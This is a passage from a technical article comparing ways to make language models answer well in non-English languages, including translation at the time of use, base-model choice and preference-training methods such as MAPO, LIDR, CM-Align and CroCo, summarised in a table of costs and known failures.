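Neither approach helps much with open questions, such as requests for advice about sleep, because no program can tell whether the answer is good. Adding a reward for responding in the right language can still be useful there, since without one a model can collapse into English, as happened with MSA.

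### Translating at the time of use

A developer can also leave the model as it is, translate the user's question into English, and translate the model's English answer back.

The chosen answers in LIDR's preliminary test are English answers translated into the target language. A system that translates each question into English and the answer back at the time of use would produce the same kind of answer if it translated the question perfectly. Yang and colleagues collected GPT-4's scores for the chosen answers before any training, and these suggest that such a system would have improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers a lot in Russian and modestly in Spanish. The CM-Align, LaCoMSA and CroCo experiments don't include this option, so they can't show whether a trained model does better.

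The advantage of translating into English first has shrunk as models have become more multilingual. In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, translating the questions gave the largest PaLM model its best average on MGSM. Two years later, *Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) found that the large version of PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, did better without translation in 94 of 108 languages.

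Translation also adds computation and delay to every request. For a 20-token question with a 300-token answer, the system has to generate roughly 620 tokens instead of 300, and the user waits for the whole English answer before seeing the first translated word. Training takes more resources at the start but adds no work to later requests, so it suits a busy service, while translation suits a rare language or a short trial.

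The English standard causes the same problems here as in training. The German customer would still get American advice about returning her shoes, unless the system also told the model where she lives. If a user asks for help improving the wording of a Swahili letter, translation may lose that wording. But a developer can replace a bad translation system in an afternoon, whereas removing translationese from a trained model takes more training.

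### Starting from a stronger model

The choice of base model can matter more than any of these methods. On m-ArenaHard, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, EuroLLM-9B without CroCo training won between 10% and 17% of comparisons with Gemma3-12B, a somewhat larger Google model. CroCo narrowed the gap by at most 4.9 points in any language and slightly widened it in German and Italian. In the CM-Align table, Llama-3.2-3B gained 18 points in code and reached 47.4%, about where Qwen2.5-3B had started.

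A developer who can switch models should compare them in the target language before trying preference training. Preference training is most useful when the licence, the size limit or the language leaves few models to choose from.

### Data, cost and known failures

The table summarises the options. It lists the resources used in the published experiments, and a developer could reduce some of them, for instance by sampling fewer answers.

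| Method | What it needs besides prompts | Main cost | Where the evidence is best | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPO | A translation model | Several answers per prompt, each with a translation score | Mathematics, with gains in code and open questions | Copies English mistakes; barely notices a wrong final number |
| LIDR | A model that translates well | One answer and one translation per prompt and language | English open questions; models that often answer in English | Fails with some small models; may teach translationese |
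| CM-Align | A measure of agreement for each task | 30 answers per prompt and language | Mathematics and code | Mistakes that the model repeats; favours typical answers |
| ICR | The model before and after English DPO | Ten answers per prompt and language | Open questions | Longer answers; inherits English preferences |
| LaCoMSA | Ordinary sentences in each language | Ten answers per prompt and language | Open questions | Weak language correction; local questions |
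| CroCo | A reward model | 64 answers per prompt and language | Open-ended requests | Little change on knowledge tests; biases of the reward model |
| CRPO | English preference pairs and a translation system | Translating both answers; training on four | Open questions, including Swahili with Llama-3-8B | No gain over SFT in Swahili and Bengali with weaker models |
| SFT on translated answers | Good English answers and a translation system | Translating the data once | Mathematics with known correct solutions | Translationese; loss of earlier abilities |
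| English preference training | English preference pairs | Lowest of the preference methods | A first step for any language | Leaves many answers in the wrong language |
| Native data with online reinforcement learning | A strong multilingual model and a reward model | Running the reward model throughout training | Open questions in major languages | Unavailable where no model writes the language well |
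| Batch-wise consistency training | The same examples in every language | Translating the examples | Yes-or-no questions about documents | Little evidence on open questions |
| Reinforcement learning with a language reward | An answer key, tests or a vote | Sampling answers throughout training | Mathematics | Can lower accuracy; can't judge open answers |
| Translation at the time of use | A translation system | About twice the generated text for every request | Models much stronger in English | Delay; mistranslated questions; advice for the wrong country |
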